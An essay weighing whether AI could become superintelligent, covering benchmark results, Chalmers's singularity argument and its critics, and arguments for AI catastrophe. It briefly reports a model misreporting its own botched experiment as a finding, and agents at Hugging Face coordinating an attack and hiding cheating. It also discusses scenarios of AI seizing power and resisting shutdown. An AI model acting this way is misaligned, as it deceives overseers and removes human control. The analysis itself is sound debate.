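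Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 99.9 per cent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that it used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Results depend heavily on the software around the model. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2, a rival model covered in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, scored 79 per cent with the standard set-up.

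A player can get a full score without playing perfectly. OpenAI describes 99.9 per cent as the limit of what the test can measure, and Kamradt described the result as parity with people. A programmer could in principle work out the fewest actions needed to finish each level, but only a player who already knew the rules could count on finishing in that number. Other players have to use some actions to learn the rules. Nobody has calculated how few actions a perfect learner would need, so no one can tell how close people are to Chollet's bound on this test.

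The result suggests that people are not right at the bound, since a machine has used fewer actions than the baseline. Chollet could answer that the machine had first been trained on a large part of the internet, which his definition counts as experience. But people also bring years of experience to the test, and nobody knows how to compare that with a machine's training.

AI models do less well on tests of ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100 per cent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65 per cent in the October round. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment in which it set the limit on answer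 length so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and to prefer their own work to better work by people. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Hong and colleagues found that a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

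We can't learn how far employees' performance could be surpassed from a machine that falls short of it. The best possible research plan might be slightly better than Epoch's or enormously better. METR's time horizons have a similar limitation, because they measure the length of the tasks agents can complete, but not how much better than a person it is possible to do them.

### Where the room is

| Task | Human standard | Is the best possible result known? | Headroom above people |
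|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | World champion | Yes, a draw | Small |
| Chess | World champion | Only with seven pieces or fewer | Large |
| Go | Top professionals | No | Large |
| Protein structures | Researchers with computers | Roughly, the accuracy of laboratory measurements | Large before AlphaFold |
| Solving open mathematical problems | The whole profession | For some problems | Large |
| Forecasting world events | Superforecasters | No, though no score can be below 0 | Probably modest |
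| Persuasion | Paid members of the public | No | Some, but unknown above experts |
| Learning new games | Ordinary players | No | Some, of unknown size |
| Research and design work | Epoch's employees | No | Unknown |

Most tasks with large, proven headroom have quick and reliable tests of success, which also make it possible to train a machine to use that headroom. Many of the "unknown" entries in the table are there because people can recognise good work but have no scale that extends beyond it, so the ceiling could be low or very high.

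Low ceilings on performance matter more for some definitions of superintelligence than for others. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a machine can qualify in a domain by performing optimally, so a perfect forecaster would qualify even if it were only slightly better than the superforecasters. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform the thirty thousand experts in their definition at virtually every kind of task. Any kind of task at which those experts would already be nearly perfect has to count as one of the exceptions that "virtually" allows.

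## Is it plausible that machines will become superintelligent?

Even if a machine could perform far better than the best humans, people might never build one. The best-known philosophical argument that they will is in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

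Chalmers adds the condition that nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. A nuclear war might stop them, and so might a law like the one Sanders and Casar propose. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would decide not to continue.

Some critics deny that machines will ever match human intelligence, while others accept that they will but deny that they would then quickly surpass it.

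### Reaching the human level

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first step. One is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the emulation need not be conscious to count as intelligent. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

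The evolutionary argument is weaker if evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Suppose intelligent life appears on only one planet in a trillion. Anyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves must live on one of those planets, so its appearance on Earth is poor evidence that it evolves easily.

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to run it on a computer. A roulette wheel is easy to model because enough past spins give reliable odds for the next one. In a complex system, the parts keep changing how they affect each other, so past behaviour is not a fair sample of future behaviour. They think human conversation is like this too.

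Even if they are right about brains, their conclusion follows only if a machine has to model the brain to match it. Chess programs surpassed people without modelling a grandmaster's neurons. An inexact model can also be useful, as climate models are.

Landgrebe and Smith argued in their book, published a few months before ChatGPT came out, that machines would not master human language. Models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which is hard to explain if there is a mathematical barrier to modelling conversation. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that speaking fluently doesn't amount to mastering a language, and models still fall short of Epoch's staff at ordinary research work. But that shortfall could have many causes, so it doesn't show that the barrier exists.

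In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more exact objection. They imagine an engineer who has examples of situations and of what people did in them. She wants to use these to find a program of limited length that responds to new situations as a person might. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. They prove that if the hardest problems in NP have no fast solution, no method can find even such a program in a reasonable time.

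The proof starts from a puzzle that computer scientists know to be hard. Someone supplies many binary strings, each paired with a single digit. Either some short program predicts the digit perfectly from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any data, she could train a program on some of the pairs and test it on others. If the trained program beat chance, a perfect short program would exist, and otherwise none would. Her method would solve the puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

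Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof requires a method that works on *any* data, whereas Dr. Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour. The mathematics uses no facts about people, so the same proof would show that no program can learn to sort photographs by subject, which programs have done well since 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Similarly, many particular 3-SAT puzzles are easy even though 3-SAT is hard in general.

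Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A person playing chess makes legal moves, and a person writing English mostly produces grammatical sentences. Learning programs can also start with assumptions that suit their data, as image-recognition networks do. A 2024 notice in Neerlandistiek describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which does not rule out programs that have the right assumptions.

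Guerzhoy considers a possible way to repair the proof. People can encrypt messages by following an algorithm, and nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text without the secret key. But a machine that couldn't guess people's secret codes would be no less human-like. He claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

Language models already predict what people write far better than chance, which suggests that much human behaviour can be learned with a feasible amount of computation. This does not strictly contradict the theorem, which concerns how the computation needed grows as situations become more complex. The theorem also covers only machines that learn to imitate people, whereas AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human without seeing a human game.

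### Going beyond it

Chalmers's second step depends on how people build the first human-level AI. He calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, however, looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

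The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), objects that this confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. A system might match people at everything and still be unable to improve itself. That is a fair warning, but the second step does not require self-improvement, because human engineers can also extend the method. They have done so for years with more computing, more data and new kinds of training, and the models have kept improving.

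Improvement could still stop near the human level if people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit. Evolution favours intelligence only when it helps animals leave descendants, and each change has to be useful as soon as it appears. Human brains also have to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, restrictions that don't apply to a data centre.

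Yudkowsky argues in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that natural selection misses designs that engineers can use. Animals never evolved steel bones or wheels, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. He adds that the range of human ability is weak evidence of what is possible, because all people share one basic brain design. If a new mental faculty needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for selection to favour the combination. Einstein's brain was therefore a variation on the usual design. These arguments give good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the upper limit, but not to think that machines could easily go far beyond it.

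Digital minds have several advantages that grow with computing power, according to Genewein and colleagues. A model can take in several books in seconds, think faster on faster chips, and hold much more in its working memory than a person can. It can move to another computer, possibly while it is running. Its owners can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas a new human expert takes decades to educate. Identical copies can pool what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that training makes to their networks. Genewein and colleagues also note disadvantages of digital minds, for example that analogue computing could in principle use less energy.

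These advantages suggest that machines could become superintelligent collectively, without any one of them being smarter than a person. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a model for every one they can run today, which is more than one for each person alive. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each working far faster than a person, would not amount to an ASI.

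This argument has a gap, because Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the *median* person. Copying such an AGI adds workers without making any of them more capable, and a million people of median mathematical ability would probably not prove a theorem that the tens of thousands of experts in the definition of ASI could not. But current models are already far better than the median person at mathematics and programming, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Copying works much better as a route to ASI with systems like that.

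Another difficulty is that adding identical copies may help less than adding different people. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson discussed this with readers of their paper *rebooting the singularity*. Kirk-Giannini imagined duplicating Ava, a talented AI researcher. He argued that a company could do better by adding Avas than by hiring more engineers, because each new hire would tend to be less able than the last, while the Avas could retrain and develop different ideas. A reader replied that a few copies might help, but that a company of only Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots.

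Copies of a machine can share work that divides into parts, but they will not catch a mistake they all make. Human groups also waste much of their ability. Yudkowsky's example is the 1999 chess match in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum. He blames the slowness of human speech, which would not limit machines.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

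Chollet thinks people are already close to the most efficient learners possible. He also argued, in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long on the sea floor. A clever person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and little knowledge to build on. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over the world. Chollet concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

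Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but says this doesn't mean it needs a lot. He says an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. He also asks why, if depending on its surroundings limits how capable a mind can be, people can be much more capable than chimpanzees, since both depend on their surroundings.

Chollet also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem. In reply, Yudkowsky compares ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another, due to Laplace, starts at 50 per cent and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about 67 per cent after 150 heads and 75 tails. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well as the fixed rule on a 73 per cent coin, and much better on most others. A person would also notice if the coin strictly alternated between heads and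 tails, a pattern that Laplace's rule cannot detect. Each predictor does well in more of the worlds that people are likely to meet than the one before it, so one mind can be more general than another even though none is best in every possible world.

Chollet's point about culture is stronger. Much of what makes a modern person capable comes from libraries, laboratories and other people, and a machine cut off from them would lose a great deal. But developers train their models on much of what people have written and connect them to computers, so the models begin with far more of human culture than any person could absorb.

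Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long time, but he denied that one such machine could design a better one by itself. He also thought that science progresses at a steady rate however many resources people put into it, and he saw no significant speed-up in mathematics since 1920. The wave of AI results in 2026 counts against his claim of a steady rate, at least in mathematics. It does not refute his view that machines and people improve together, since people chose many of the problems and built the tools that check the proofs.

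### How fast could the rise be?

Chalmers's third step is a more careful version of Good's intelligence explosion. It relies on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines can improve for ever without becoming more than 22 per cent more intelligent than the first generation.

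Chalmers also restates the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version requires only one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. He admits that nobody knows how many other abilities would rise. A machine that became ever better at programming might also become better at physics but no better at making peace. Current models are better at proving theorems than at planning research, which shows that such uneven progress is a real possibility.

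Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were many times more intelligent than people. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that such gains would last.

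He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at the same rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Rapid growth often runs into limits that earlier figures do not show. In a well-known model from 1960, world population would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued, but it is now about eight billion.

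Bottlenecks, such as slow experiments, are another problem. In Thorstad's example, a tenth of the work cannot speed up at all, so the whole job can go at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky accepts the principle, but suggests that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress fifty times, even if they could do no new experiments in physics or biology. His figure assumes that about 2 per cent of the work can't go any faster, but nobody knows the true share for AI research.

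Thorstad's claim about performance is less convincing. He says that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and 800 points about 100 to 1, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had pointed out that an argument about the growth of intelligence can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

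Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of ability that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizons now look like one, since they have been doubling every few months. But companies were also increasing their computing power exponentially over the same period, so the trend does not show that AI's own contributions to research would be enough to sustain it.

Genewein and colleagues reply most directly to the point about ideas. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, but a company could increase its AI researchers by the same factor within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Whether growth then speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder.

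Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each time they double the efficiency of their software, twice as many of them can run. The first doubling takes a year. Each further doubling is faster than the last only if it requires less than twice as much work. If each requires one and a half times as much work as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and ten doublings take less than four years. If each requires three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and ten doublings take about 113 years.

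Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use evidence from past software research to estimate which side of this line AI is on. The 90 per cent range of one estimate they discuss corresponds to factors between about 1.3 and 2.3, so either outcome is possible. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that progress in one field speeds up progress in others, as when better chips speed up work on software. This makes an explosion more likely than it would seem from looking at any one field alone.

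Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that the rise would be explosive, though it still could be even if research gets harder, as his critics point out. His objections are about how fast machines could pull ahead, so even if they are all correct, people could still reach superintelligence gradually by adding chips and improving their methods over many decades.

### What arguments about catastrophe need

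According to Thorstad, the best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In their scenario, one project's machine becomes so much more intelligent than everyone else within days or months that it can impose its will on the world. They argue that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. People would therefore lose control of their future unless the machine's builders had given it the right goals.

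This version needs both a vastly superior mind and a fast rise. If the rise were slower, rival companies and governments would have time to build comparable systems and respond. A machine with a smaller lead might try to take over and fail.

Yudkowsky thinks that people could not foresee a superintelligence's methods, and compares them to someone in 1517 looking at the design of an air conditioner. That person would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. But they lacked only knowledge, which someone could have taught them, so this part of the argument works even if Deutsch is right that people can understand anything.

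Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 argument concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research, persuasion or military strategy. These systems could be worse than people at everything else, so the argument does not require a vastly superior mind. Carlsmith gave each step of the argument a probability for the period up to 2070.

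| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

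Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. By late 2026 the first two steps look considerably more likely than they did in 2021, but treating both as certain would raise the original result only to about 10 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether people can make such systems safe and stop unsafe ones, and defining superintelligence would do little to settle either question.

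In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini similarly separate the claim that AI systems might seek power from the claims that they might get it and that the result could be catastrophic. A machine could seek power without being more intelligent than a person. How far its abilities exceed ours mainly affects whether it would succeed.

Thorstad thinks arguments like Carlsmith's still have to show how hacking, money and influence could together permanently defeat humanity, rather than just cause a financial disaster. This is reasonable, because even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. He also thinks that if the danger is further away, it may be better to leave some of the work on preventing it to later generations, who will know more about the technology. The fast pace of AI progress since 2024 has weakened that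 point.

Large numbers could make up for some of what a single system lacks. A million copies of a model only as good as an expert hacker could attack a million targets at once, without sleeping. The copies would have to work together against people, and even identical copies might not, since different instructions could set them against each other. In the incident at Hugging Face, more than a thousand agents did coordinate an attack and try to hide their cheating, though they were nowhere near superintelligent or able to take over the world.

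If we drop the idea of a vastly superior mind, we lose the strongest reason to think that we couldn't recover from the first serious failure. Weaker systems would probably fail in visible ways first, and developers could learn from those failures if they had time. But a company that releases a much more capable model every few months may still be investigating one model's failures when the next is already in use. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weaker version of the hypothesis Thorstad attacks is nearly as worrying for safety as the full version, and easier to defend.
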